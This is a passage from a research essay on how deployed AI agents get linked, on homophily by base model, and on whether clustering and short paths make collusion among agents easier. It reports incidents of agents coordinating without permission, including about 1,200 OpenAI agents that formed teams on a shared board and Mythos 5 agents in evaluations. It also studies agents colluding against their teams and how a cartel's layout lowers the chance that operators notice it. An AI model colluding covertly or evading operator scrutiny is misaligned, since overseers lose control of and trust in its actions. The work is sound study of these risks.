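Hou and Ji's comparison network is the best example because it covers both clustering and assortativity. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* used a comparison network only for path length, and Calin used a purely random network, which does not preserve degrees. Holtz's description of the network includes no random comparison. Ideally, rewiring would swap only links formed on the same day and in the same submolt. Any remaining above-chance similarity between partners would then be harder to attribute to shared topics or hours of activity.

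Only one of these datasets records base models. Lu and colleagues had profiles for 149,574 agents that include a self-reported base model, but they did not use them to test for homophily. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) provides a simple measure that could be applied to such data. It divides the share of links that join members of the same group by the share expected if agents picked partners at random. A result of 1 means no homophily beyond what group sizes produce.

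Hubs can distort this measure too. Suppose two base models each run half of the agents, but the agents on one model are more active and have 80 per cent of all link ends. Random linking would then make 68 per cent of links same-model (0.8² + 0.2²). The measure's baseline is 50 per cent, so its value would be 1.36 even though no agent preferred its own model. Comparing the real network with rewired versions would avoid this error, because rewiring keeps each agent's number of links the same.

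Two linked agents that both write about cryptocurrency may have linked because they already shared the interest, or one may have picked it up from the other after they linked. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing what the agents wrote before they first made contact. This is hardly possible for many Moltbook accounts, since 46 per cent of those studied by Price and colleagues posted or commented only once.

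The Chirper data are better suited to this question because they cover a full year. Over that time, similarity between linked agents rose about sixfold, including among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. That suggests strong influence, although part of the rise could come from the whole platform drifting towards the same topics. The paper's figure of 1.91 was meant to measure similarity at the moment a link formed. However, the appendix says the comparison covers the accounts an agent follows at a given date, which would include older links. If so, some of the 1.91 reflects agents that had grown more alike after linking. An experiment in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also points to influence. Compared with people, language models generally moved further towards their peers' opinions but chose peers slightly less similar to themselves.

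Even exact timing cannot fully solve the problem. Price and colleagues cite Shalizi and Thomas (2011), who argued that homophily and influence are generally confounded in observational studies of networks. Suppose two agents link in January because both their owners follow cryptocurrency news, and in March both owners tell their agents to promote a new coin. The agents have become more similar since linking, as they would if one had influenced the other, but neither did. This difficulty largely disappears when a study compares the agents' base models, since messages cannot change them, but the study would still need dated records in case an owner switched an agent to a different model.

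Human steering is hardest to rule out on Moltbook. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw that implied the platform did little or nothing to check whether a person or an agent was operating an account. They concluded that public data could not settle the question. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI.

Lu and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts using four signals: very high volume, posts less than a second apart, near-identical text, and many accounts posting to one thread within seconds. They found at least one signal in 66 per cent of agents, two or more in only 37 per cent, and three in almost none. They checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94 per cent had been flagged correctly. But most of these signals detect automation, which is normal for an AI agent, and an agent following its owner's instructions at a moderate pace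 would trigger none of them. Lu and colleagues also found that 35 per cent of profiles had a verified account on X (formerly Twitter), which indicates a human owner but not how much the owner controls.

Chirper comes closest to meeting this condition, because its agents choose their own actions once they have a backstory. Calin says that most agents on Pilot Protocol joined without human help, but that the data don't show which agents people deployed by hand.

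Researchers could already use the public Moltbook data to attempt a first test of homophily by base model. They could take the first contact between each pair of agents, leave out pairs that already had a partner in common, and compare the share of same-model contacts with the share in networks rewired within each day and submolt. Repeating the analysis without the flagged accounts would show how much the result depended on them. The main weakness would be that the models are self-reported, and random errors in those reports would make homophily look weaker than it is.

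A controlled experiment would avoid that weakness. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with no assigned task chose whom to contact on three simulated platforms. Researchers using a similar set-up could assign the base models at random, record every contact from the start, and know that no owner was steering the agents. However, 50 agents are too few to show whether a preference for the same base model would create tight clusters in a network of thousands.

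## Who decides which deployed agents can talk to each other?

People make most of these decisions, usually before an agent starts work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users. Sixteen had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and only inside a sandbox. Of 67 deployed systems in the accompanying survey, 8 per cent mainly served other software, which includes other agents, and the rest served people.

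Many deployed agents therefore probably have no links to other agents. Datadog, a software-monitoring company, examined records from more than a thousand customers for its *State of AI Engineering* (2026). It found that 59 per cent of requests to agents led to a single service call and only 18 per cent to three or more, and concluded that most agents still run as one self-contained program. These figures date from 2025 and early 2026, and companies have since released more products that bring several people's agents together.

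Where agents do have links, the arrangement of the system largely settles whether similar agents meet.

### Coordinators and fixed teams

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes three common layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next in a fixed order. In a star, a coordinating agent hands out tasks to workers and collects the results. In a mesh, agents talk to each other more freely, for example to brainstorm.

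Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for answering research questions, is a star network, with each subagent linked only to a lead agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how the lead splits a question among the subagents, which are all instances of Claude 4. Anthropic's prompt sets the subagents' roles, such as searching or handling citations, and how many to start. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes more contact between agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel and coordinate with each other. Any two teammates that exchange messages form a triangle with the lead, so the network gets closer to fully linked as more pairs talk.

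Business customers often choose the links between agents themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, and eight of those let customers lay out a workflow on a visual canvas.

In all these systems, two agents are linked because one needs the other's work. Having the same skill is a poor reason for a link. For example, two search agents can each work on half of a question without communicating, but both have to report to an agent with a different role. Linked agents may still share a base model, because a coordinator that starts its own workers often starts copies of the model it runs on.

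### Directories and marketplaces

A purchasing agent that needs help from outside its own company first has to find a suitable agent. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft for a possible internet standard, notes that the agent can do this before a task, by reading a fixed list of contacts, or during the task, by querying a directory. With a fixed list the owner has already chosen the link, while an agent that queries a directory has some choice.

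The best-known rules for such contacts are the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. Under A2A, every agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a short file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. If a purchasing agent needed another agent to arrange customs clearance, a link would form in four steps:

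1. The purchasing agent obtains some agent cards. The A2A project's guide to discovery lists three ways to do this. The agent can fetch a card from a standard address on a web domain it knows, it can query a registry by skill, tag or provider, or its owner can give it the card in advance.
2. It reads the skills on each card, which come with descriptions and examples, and picks an agent.
3. It goes down the card's list of connection methods and uses the first one it supports.
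4. It sends a message. The other agent either replies at once or opens a task, whose status the purchasing agent can follow until the work is done.

Base model plays no official part in deciding which agents can talk to each other. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists required fields, such as name, description, skills and connection methods, and optional ones, such as provider and icon, but neither list includes the base model. Ghumare adds that the protocol keeps an agent's model, memory, tools and plans hidden from other agents. This matters because the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' voting games split into groups by model family only when they could see labels. An A2A card does not supply that label by default, although a provider's name or a free-text description could reveal it.

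The wording of a card could still influence which agent is chosen. Ghumare compares the examples on a card to product copy, since routing agents read them when deciding where to send work. If agents were drawn to one model's writing style, as in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social network, links would concentrate on that model's agents, creating hubs rather than same-model groups.

Searching by skill tends to link unlike agents, because an agent rarely needs to hire another agent for something it already does. This can leave a network with no triangles. For example, if links in a market form only between buying agents and selling agents, two partners of the same buyer are both sellers, so they have no link to each other. Clustering is then zero, however many links there are.

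In trades with more than two roles, however, agents with different skills can form a triangle. For example, a buyer's agent, a carrier's agent and an insurer's agent might all message each other about one shipment. A directory can therefore produce clusters of agents that complement each other, and an investigator who saw only the triangles might mistake them for clusters of similar agents.

Less obviously, similarity can also enter a directory through the company that runs it. According to the A2A guide, a registry can be anything from one team's private catalogue to a public marketplace, and it can return different cards to different clients. The operator therefore decides which agents can find each other before any agent makes a choice. If a vendor runs a registry for its own customers, the agents in it may well share a base model. A public marketplace that showed how many customers each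 agent has might instead create hubs, since newcomers in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments usually chose the most popular members when popularity was the only information they saw.

Technical compatibility also limits which agents can talk to each other. Only 6 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index supported A2A, and all six were business platforms. Agents built on those platforms could use the protocol to reach each other, but not the other 24. Even two agents that support A2A may be incompatible, because one that uses only version 0.3 cannot communicate with one that offers only version 1.0. Agents with similar software would therefore be linked more often than chance predicts, even if they all chose partners purely on skill.

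### Shared boards and files

Any agent that can read and write to a shared board can reach every other agent on it without anyone linking them pair by pair, so the links depend on which agents have access to the board.

In several recent products, agents meet through links that already exist between their owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions Slack channels that bring agents such as Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot into a team's conversations, and a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order. The owners work together or are having lunch together, so any homophily among them, for instance by profession or employer, carries over to the agents. The agents' base models can still differ if each person picks an agent separately.

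When one developer sets up a whole group of agents, they usually all run on the same base model. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt that asked them to look for flaws in 15 software projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All 1,000 ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

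### One hundred agents in five layouts

Layout greatly affects clustering and path length, even if the agents stay the same. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs.

In a star network, one coordinator is linked to 99 workers. No two workers are linked, so there are no triangles and clustering is 0. The 99 pairs that include the coordinator are one step apart and the other 4,851 are two steps apart, so the average distance is (99 + 9,702) / 4,950 = 1.98 steps.

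Alternatively, the agents could form ten teams of ten. Everyone within a team is linked, and so are the ten team leads. The ten teams contain 120 triangles each and the leads form another 120, for a total of 1,320. An ordinary member has nine partners and is at the centre of 36 connected triples, while a lead has 18 partners and is at the centre of 153. There are 90 × 36 + 10 × 153 = 4,770 triples in total, so clustering is 3 × 1,320 / 4,770 = 0.83. Two ordinary members of different teams are three steps apart, because a message goes through both leads. The average path length over all pairs is 2.64.

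A board that all 100 agents read puts each of them in direct contact with every other. It acts as a complete network, so clustering and path length are both 1.

The table adds a chain and a market. In the market, each of 50 buying agents is linked to ten selling agents chosen at random from 50. The chance figure is again the share of possible links that exist.

| Layout | Links | Clustering | Clustering by chance | Path length |
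|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 0 | 0.02 | 33.7 |
| Star | 99 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Ten linked teams | 495 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 2.64 |
| Buyers and sellers | 500 | 0 | 0.10 | about 2.4 |
| Board that everyone reads | 4,950 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the linked teams have more clustering than chance would produce. Their clustering is 0.83, while the market has none, even though the two networks have almost the same number of links and similar path lengths.

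The team layout also has the two kinds of link that a small-world network needs. The 450 links within teams create most of the triangles. The 45 links between leads, 9 per cent of the total, are the shortcuts, and without them the ten teams would be cut off from each other. If more teams of ten were added and all leads stayed linked, the average path would never exceed 2.8 steps. But each new team would add a link for every existing lead, so a company with hundreds of teams would probably add another layer of coordinators.

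The clustering of agents on a shared board depends on whether the board counts as a node. If only the agents count, each is linked to every other and clustering is 1, but if the board counts too, each agent is linked only to the board and clustering is 0. Both representations are valid. The first shows which agents can reach each other, and the second shows that every message passes through one place, where an operator could read or stop it. A study that reports clustering for agents on a board needs to state which representation it used.

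None of these calculations involves similarity. A developer who wanted clusters and short paths could get both by linking teams through their leads, whatever models the agents ran on.

### Where design brings similar agents together

When whoever sets up a group of linked agents also gives them the same base model, the result is induced homophily.

Homophily can't be measured within a single team of copies, because every link joins agents on the same model and so would every random link. It appears only across several teams. Suppose that in the layout with ten teams, five teams run on one base model and five on another. All 450 links within teams and 20 of the 45 links between leads then join agents on the same model. That is 95 per cent of all links, compared with 49 per cent under random linking. If each team instead used five agents of each model, and the leads were also evenly split,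 the share would fall to 44 per cent, while clustering would stay at 0.83.

Buying from one vendor has the same effect as starting copies. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, supports only OpenAI models and selects one automatically. Two agents that a customer builds there will have the same model developer, even if the customer never thought about it. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among several developers' models. But nearly all of the 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so two companies that buy from different vendors can easily end up with related models.

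Copies of an agent become less alike once they start working. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws started with the same prompt and kept the same base model, but their contexts came to differ as they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

Surveys suggest that most companies now use several models:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Organisations using three or more models | More than 70 per cent |
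| LangChain | Organisations using several models, in production or development | More than three quarters |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems that combine several models | 59 per cent |

The second row comes from *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people by LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents.

Figures for whole organisations are a poor guide to links between individual agents. If a company uses one model for its pricing team, another for purchasing and a third for support, every link within a team may still join agents on the same model. Datadog also found that companies are quick to try new models but slow to retire old ones, so the models a company uses can include successive versions from one developer.

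Pan and colleagues' figure is the most relevant because it describes individual systems, but it rests on only 22 answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 77 per cent. The figure also covers more than teams of different language models. Some of the systems they studied in interviews paired a language model with a speech model or a model specialised in chemistry. None of the three surveys counts the links between agents on different base models, and measuring homophily requires that count.

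The reasons for mixing models, though, affect which agents are linked. One reason is cost, since a developer can send simple subtasks to small, cheap models and save a powerful one for complex reasoning. If a star network has a powerful model as its coordinator and 99 workers on a single cheaper model, none of its links joins agents on the same model, although 98 per cent of all pairs share one. An attempt to save money is enough to produce this pattern, which is the opposite of homophily.

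Accuracy is another reason. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on formal logic questions, which they answered by voting or debate. Teams that mixed base models did better than same-size teams built on the best single model, even when the single-model agents had varied prompts. Adding more agents of the same kind often brought small or unstable gains. This is only one benchmark, but models that make different mistakes should generally be better at catching each other's errors.

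Maintenance, however, gives developers a reason to leave each workflow on the model it was built for, even as the company as a whole adds more models. Developers tune their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, and Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model can break a workflow. Some teams therefore keep an old model running alongside its replacement.

### When the design does not settle the links

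Agents may not use a channel that is open to them. In Anthropic's game-building trials, groups of up to 80 agents had a shared forum and a shared store of code. Agents on two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by seldom working on each other's files. Anthropic also told the agents which kinds of team to form, or named one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference. A developer's diagram of such a group could show every agent linked to every other, or all of them linked to one central agent, even when records showed little collaboration.

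Developers may also leave more of the decision to the agents. Epoch AI expects fixed roles to give way to models that learn in training how to work together and decide how many subagents to start, which types to use, and how to divide the work. The reasoning is that an agent in the middle of a task knows more about what it needs than a programmer who wrote the prompt months earlier. Agents' preferences would then matter more. If coordinators kept starting copies of themselves, same-model links would become more common, but a coordinator with access to many models might learn that a mixed team does better.

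Agents can form links that nobody intended. The clearest case is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board.

The resulting network combined several of the layouts that designers use. The board let any of the 1,200 agents reach any other, which makes about 719,000 possible pairs. The recorded exchanges must have connected far fewer pairs. If each of the board's roughly 70,000 messages and files had gone from one agent to one other, they would have connected at most about a tenth of the pairs.

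Some agents that had been given identical tasks formed teams. No designer had put them together, so this looks like choice homophily, but the similarity that mattered was the task. Two agents with the same task can use each other's results directly, which gives them a practical reason to team up even if they have no preference for similar partners. It is harder to tell whether sharing a base model mattered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that the agents ran on two OpenAI models. With only two models, at least half of all links would be between agents on the same model even if the agents had ignored the model.

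The network also developed a hub, although no developer had assigned that role. One agent, while active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. This was a much looser arrangement than a star, in which the coordinator issues all of them.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, connects this to how companies train agents. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work as subagents under a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, agents that have learned to take assignments from a coordinator may also take them from a peer, recreating the training layout where developers wanted no links at all. Anderson also cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents on Anthropic's Mythos 5 too coordinated without permission, with agents in other evaluation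 runs.

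## Do clusters and short paths make collusion easier?

A cartel holds together only if its members expect to lose by cheating. A seller that secretly undercuts the agreed price wins extra business until the others find out and cut their own prices, so the sooner they find out, the less it gains. If agents learn about cheating through messages, short paths should make collusion more stable because word reaches the others sooner. Clusters could also make collusion easier, because a cheater in a cluster could lose several partners that are connected to each other, and an undecided agent there may see several others that have already joined.

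### The delay before punishment

Suppose an agent earns 0.20 per period while everyone colludes, 0.34 while it cheats unnoticed, and 0.08 once the others respond by competing for good. Let *t* be the number of periods before they respond, and δ the weight the agent gives to profit in the next period relative to profit now. The two strategies are then worth

colluding: 0.20 / (1 − δ)

cheating: (0.34 × (1 − δ^*t*) + 0.08 × δ^*t*) / (1 − δ)

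Colluding is worth at least as much as cheating if 0.20 ≥ 0.34 − 0.26 × δ^*t*, which means that δ^*t* must be at least 0.54. The longer the delay, the more the agent has to care about the future:

| Periods before punishment | Smallest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

If news of cheating travels one link per period, the delay in periods equals the number of links between the cheater and the agents that will retaliate. On the earlier ring of 1,000 agents, the average was 50 links without shortcuts and about nine after rerouting 1 per cent of the links. The shortcuts therefore lower the δ required for collusion from 0.988 to 0.934. An agent that saw a 5 per cent chance of the market closing in each period, and so had a δ of 0.95, would collude only with the shortcuts. The calculation somewhat overstates how hard it is to sustain collusion,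 since agents near the cheater would hear early and could cut prices before the rest.

The effect of path length depends heavily on the assumption that news travels one link per period, where a period is the time between one pricing decision and the next. If suppliers change their prices weekly, software agents could pass a message along 50 links long before the next change, and path length would make almost no difference. Delay also matters little to a patient agent. If its only reason to discount the future were an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, it would collude unless it could cheat undetected for about six and a half years. Short paths therefore matter most when news travels slowly relative to decisions, or when the agents' dealings may soon end.

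Clusters and short paths matter less when prices are public, because everyone sees a price cut at once. Agents in pricing experiments can therefore punish each other without exchanging messages. Clusters and short paths matter more for secret discounts and private contracts, which other agents may learn of only if someone passes the news on. Even then, if all members of a cartel are linked to each other, news takes one period to reach them, however far apart the other agents in the market are.

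Distance in a network affects cooperation, at least among people. *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement* (Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy), a field experiment in 34 Indian villages, found that socially close pairs cooperated even when nothing enforced their agreement, while distant pairs did not. Without enforcement, pairs whose members differed in importance within the network also cooperated less. Close pairs may trust each other more, so the experiment does not show that they cooperated because news travels faster over short paths.

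### Common contacts as enforcers

Some partners deal with each other so rarely that the threat of losing one partnership is too weak to keep them honest. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies how a network can make up for this when people exchange favours.

A supplier might do a partner a favour by deliberately bidding high so that the partner wins a contract. Suppose each favour costs an agent 5 in lost profit, and each partnership is worth 4 in future favours. Two agents on their own cannot sustain the exchange, because an agent that refuses a favour saves 5 and loses 4.

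When three agents are all linked to each other, an agent loses more by refusing a favour. If A refuses B, B stops dealing with A, which leaves A with only C as a partner. A single partnership is worth less than a favour, so C can work out that A will now refuse it too. C therefore also stops dealing with A, and A loses 8 instead of 4.

A ring in which each agent has two partners that are not linked to each other would also put 8 at stake, but a break between two agents would spread around the ring. Once A and B stop dealing, each has one partner left and refuses to deal with it. Those partners then have only one partner each, so they refuse in turn. In a triangle, B and C also stop dealing with each other, but the collapse goes no further because any other triangles they belong to survive.

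Jackson and colleagues show that if enforcement must be local in this sense and survive renegotiation, any two individuals who exchange favours must have a common friend. In symmetric settings, the resulting networks are "social quilts", which are fully linked groups joined in a tree-like pattern. Short paths alone do not meet this condition, since a star with a coordinator in the middle has short paths but no two linked agents with a common contact.

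The argument applies to agents that meet rarely, such as suppliers bidding for an annual contract. Two agents that trade every hour have enough future business at stake to deter cheating without a third agent. Agents must also remember who refused whom, which an agent that starts each task with an empty context cannot do unless it keeps records elsewhere.

### Agreements that need several examples

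A cartel also has to recruit members, and hearing about a price rise is easier than joining it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which a person can catch from one source, from complex ones, which require contact with two or more. News and disease are usually simple. Strikes and risky innovations are often complex, because joining has fewer drawbacks, or seems more credible or legitimate, once several others have joined. Raising a price is probably complex too, since a seller that follows only one rival can lose its customers to the others.

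Complex contagions need what Centola and Macy call wide bridges, meaning several links between two neighbourhoods. On a ring where each agent has *z* links, the widest bridge has *z*(*z* + 2)/8 links. If agents adopt a behaviour only after seeing *a* partners adopt it, the behaviour needs a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links to spread.

With ten links per agent, the widest bridge has 15 links. A behaviour that needs two examples requires a bridge of three links, so it spreads easily around the ring. A behaviour that needs five examples requires all 15 links and can only just spread, and one that needs six cannot spread.

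A single shortcut, or bridge of width one, can carry news across the ring, but an agent at the far end that needs to see two examples before adopting a behaviour will see only one. That behaviour can spread across the ring only if three shortcuts connect the same two neighbourhoods. Two of them give one agent the examples it needs, and another agent then sees one example from that agent and one through the third shortcut. Centola and Macy point out that three random links are very unlikely to line up this way, even on a ring of 16 agents. Rerouting links to create shortcuts also removes the local links that were spreading the behaviour.

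They simulated the trade-off on a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight links each. For behaviours that needed two examples, rerouting very few links did not help the behaviour spread. Rerouting more links made it spread faster, but past a critical point it abruptly stopped spreading. At low thresholds, a small-world network therefore spread behaviour faster than either a more clustered or a more random one.

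This is the best theoretical reason to worry about the forty companies. A small-world network can have enough clustering for recruiting members and enough shortcuts for spreading news of cheating. The number of shortcuts also seems to matter, because too many would break up the clusters that recruitment depends on.

The result depends on how strictly agents follow the threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, let agents occasionally adopt a behaviour after a single example. They proved that, on a large ring, random long links then speed up the spread even of behaviours that normally need several examples. For a behaviour that normally needs two, the chance of adopting after one only has to exceed roughly one over the square root of the number of agents, ignoring slowly growing factors, which is about one in a thousand for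 a million agents. In simulations on hundreds of real social networks, adding random links also sped up the spread more than adding links that closed triangles.

Language models choose with some randomness, so a few agents would probably follow a single example. But the reversal also requires that adopters do not readily go back to their old behavior. An agent that raises its price alone can cut it again at the next opportunity, before anyone else has followed. Centola and Macy's original result may therefore be the better guide for prices. Long links should help spread things that an agent keeps after getting them, such as a script for cheating on a benchmark.

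Wide bridges can also cover long distances. *Complex contagions* (2022), a review chapter, notes that social media platforms can create them between people who live far apart. Two companies could unintentionally form one if 20 purchasing agents at one company regularly dealt with 20 sales agents at the other.

### Why a cluster may not be enough

A cluster that is good at sustaining an agreement may also keep it from spreading to other agents. Suppose ten of 1,000 competing sellers form a tight group and raise their prices together. If customers can easily switch to the other 990, the group loses most of its business. The same ten agents could do serious harm if they were the only suppliers of a part or the only bidders in a region. Collusion within a cluster is profitable only if its members are each other's main competitors, and a shared base model or owner does not guarantee that they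 are.

Secrecy is another reason to avoid dense links. Jaspers (2019) describes a widely recognised trade-off in covert networks between communicating efficiently and staying concealed. Each additional link gives outsiders another chance to notice the collusion. Suppose ten agents collude, and each link between them has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing the cartel, for example if an operator reads the messages. The table compares four ways to connect them. The last column assumes that punishment starts only when the news has reached every member.

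| Layout of ten colluding agents | Links | Chance of exposure in a year | Longest path | Smallest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 45 | 36 per cent | 1 | 0.54 |
| Two linked groups of five | 21 | 19 per cent | 3 | 0.81 |
| Star | 9 | 9 per cent | 2 | 0.73 |
| Chain | 9 | 9 per cent | 9 | 0.93 |

The star does well on both counts even though it has no clustering. But its coordinator knows about everything, so an investigator who questioned it or read its logs would uncover the whole cartel. The star also lacks the common contacts that agents need to exchange favours. A hub would best suit colluders who deal with each other often and fear exposure, while a cluster would better suit those who deal rarely and face little scrutiny.

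### Human cartels

Records of real cartels suggest that secrecy does limit communication. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises a 1993 study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and more than 20 product lines. Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, those for switchgear, transformers and turbines. They concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency.

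The amount of information the conspirators had to handle also mattered. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies needed relatively little and were decentralised, while the turbine conspiracy was more complicated and more centralised. Experiments with small groups that had nothing to hide had led researchers to expect the opposite, that simple tasks would be coordinated centrally.

Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission records to reconstruct communication in a cartel of graphite electrode makers. This cartel was also decentralised, and few of the possible links between participants existed. Ponce and Roldán think this may have been a deliberate precaution. Participants' rank in their companies was important in how they organised meetings.

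A network of who bids against whom can look very different. Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, linked firms that bid for the same public contracts, with heavier links for those that did so more often. They then searched for groups with two properties:

- **Coherence** is the geometric mean of the link weights within the group divided by their arithmetic mean. Three firms that each meet the others ten times score 1. If one pair meets 28 times and the other two pairs once each, the average is still ten, but the score falls to 0.30.
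- **Exclusivity** is the share of the members' total link weight that stays within the group. It is high when they rarely bid against outsiders.

Wachs and Kertész first tested the method on a known case of collusion, in the market for school milk in Ohio in the 1980s. Two dairies confessed to rigging bids around Cincinnati with a third, which later settled. The method identified the three as a group in every year from 1981 to 1990, and they scored high on both measures. Few other groups did, in either the real data or randomised versions where firms bid on the same number of contracts but against different rivals.

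They then applied it to nearly 150,000 contracts in the Republic of Georgia from 2011 to 2016. They called a group suspicious if it scored above the 80th percentile of the randomised groups on both measures.

| Average for each kind of group | Suspicious groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the maximum the buyer had set | 0.938 | 0.914 |
| Spread of prices across contracts | 0.098 | 0.117 |
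| Spread of bids within a contract | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Share with a member that protested another's win | 0.134 | 0.237 |

All four differences point towards collusion. Cartels keep prices high and stable, their fake losing bids tend to be close to the winning one, and their members have little reason to challenge each other's wins. But Georgia's competition authority had confirmed no cartels in these markets, so nobody could check how many of the suspicious groups were colluding. Three firms in a remote district might also meet constantly, face few outsiders and charge more without colluding, because few other firms want to work there.

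The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they concern different networks. A cartel's members can form a tight, isolated group in their market while talking to each other as little as possible. Only the conversations correspond to links between agents as defined here. Wachs and Kertész's result therefore suggests that investigators should look for groups of agents that keep meeting the same few competitors, but it provides little evidence that such agents need many message channels.

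### Who can overturn a convention

Experiments on AI agents can vary the links directly, as Passaro and colleagues did with the naming game. Two agents at a time each pick one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five exchanges and has no incentive to make the whole population agree. To simulate up to 100,000 agents without querying the models every time, they used the recorded probability that each of four language models would pick each word given each possible memory.

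Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. Populations of QwQ-32B agents with four random links per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as populations in which any two agents could meet. With 16 links per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama 3.1 agents did not follow this pattern, and for some pairs of words they agreed faster on the sparse networks.

The researchers also measured how many agents it takes to overturn a convention everyone already follows. They planted agents that always used the other word and looked for the smallest share that changed the population's choice in at least half the runs. The table gives the medians for 10,000 agents on two networks, one with large hubs and one in which most agents had four or five links.

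| Where the committed agents were | Network with large hubs | Network with similar degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Random agents | 16 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Least-connected agents | 35 per cent | 15 per cent |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker would typically need about 260 of the best-connected agents, 1,600 random ones or 3,500 of the least connected. This order held in every condition, apart from ties.

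Differences in how many links agents have explain most of the gap. Agents met by activating links at random, so one with 50 links took part in ten times as many exchanges as one with five. The best-connected 2.6 per cent of agents hold about 16 per cent of all link ends, as do a random 16 per cent of agents and the least-connected 35 per cent. On the other network, the three corresponding groups each hold about 13 per cent. The number of committed agents therefore seems to matter much less than the share of exchanges they take part in. An operator could measure that share from message logs.

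The medians also hide large differences between models. When any agent could meet any other, the median share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama to 43.5 per cent for QwQ-32B, depending partly on whether the model preferred that convention. The choice of base model can thus matter more than the network's structure.

This experiment cannot show whether clusters or homophily make a difference. The researchers linked agents at random, fixing only the number of links each one had, so clustering was close to zero. In the network with four links per agent, the clustering expected by chance is about 0.0002. All agents in a population also followed the same model's probabilities, so none was more similar to its partners than to other agents.

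Comparing fixed and changing partners gives some support to the idea that local agreements can fail to spread. When the researchers reshuffled all the links before every exchange, the median time to agreement fell by 14 per cent, and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest conditions. They infer that agents with lasting partners settle on local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population. Yet for one pair of words, Llama agents reached agreement only when they kept the same few partners. Clusters might strengthen both effects, but this has not been tested.

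Conventions also differ from collusion in their incentives. An agent in the naming game loses points when it departs from the common word, whereas a cartel member that undercuts the common price gains, at least until the others respond. The experiment therefore shows how a few well-connected agents might change which price a group treats as normal, or which signal it uses to coordinate. It does not show that the group would keep to a high price when each member could profit by undercutting it. Unlike collusion, a convention need not harm anyone, and many are useful.

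### Collusion inside a cooperative team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had a chance to work against their own team. The agents discussed a joint task, such as dividing up software tickets or scheduling meetings, for several rounds and then acted. Each task had a known scoring rule, so the researchers could measure each agent's regret, which is the reward it gave up compared with its best available choice. A pair of agents had an advantage if its regret was lower than the rest of the team's.

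The simplest change to the network was to add one link, a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, an AI judge rated the conversations with this link 0.51 points more collusive on a scale from 0 to 5 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage did not reliably increase, rising in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance.

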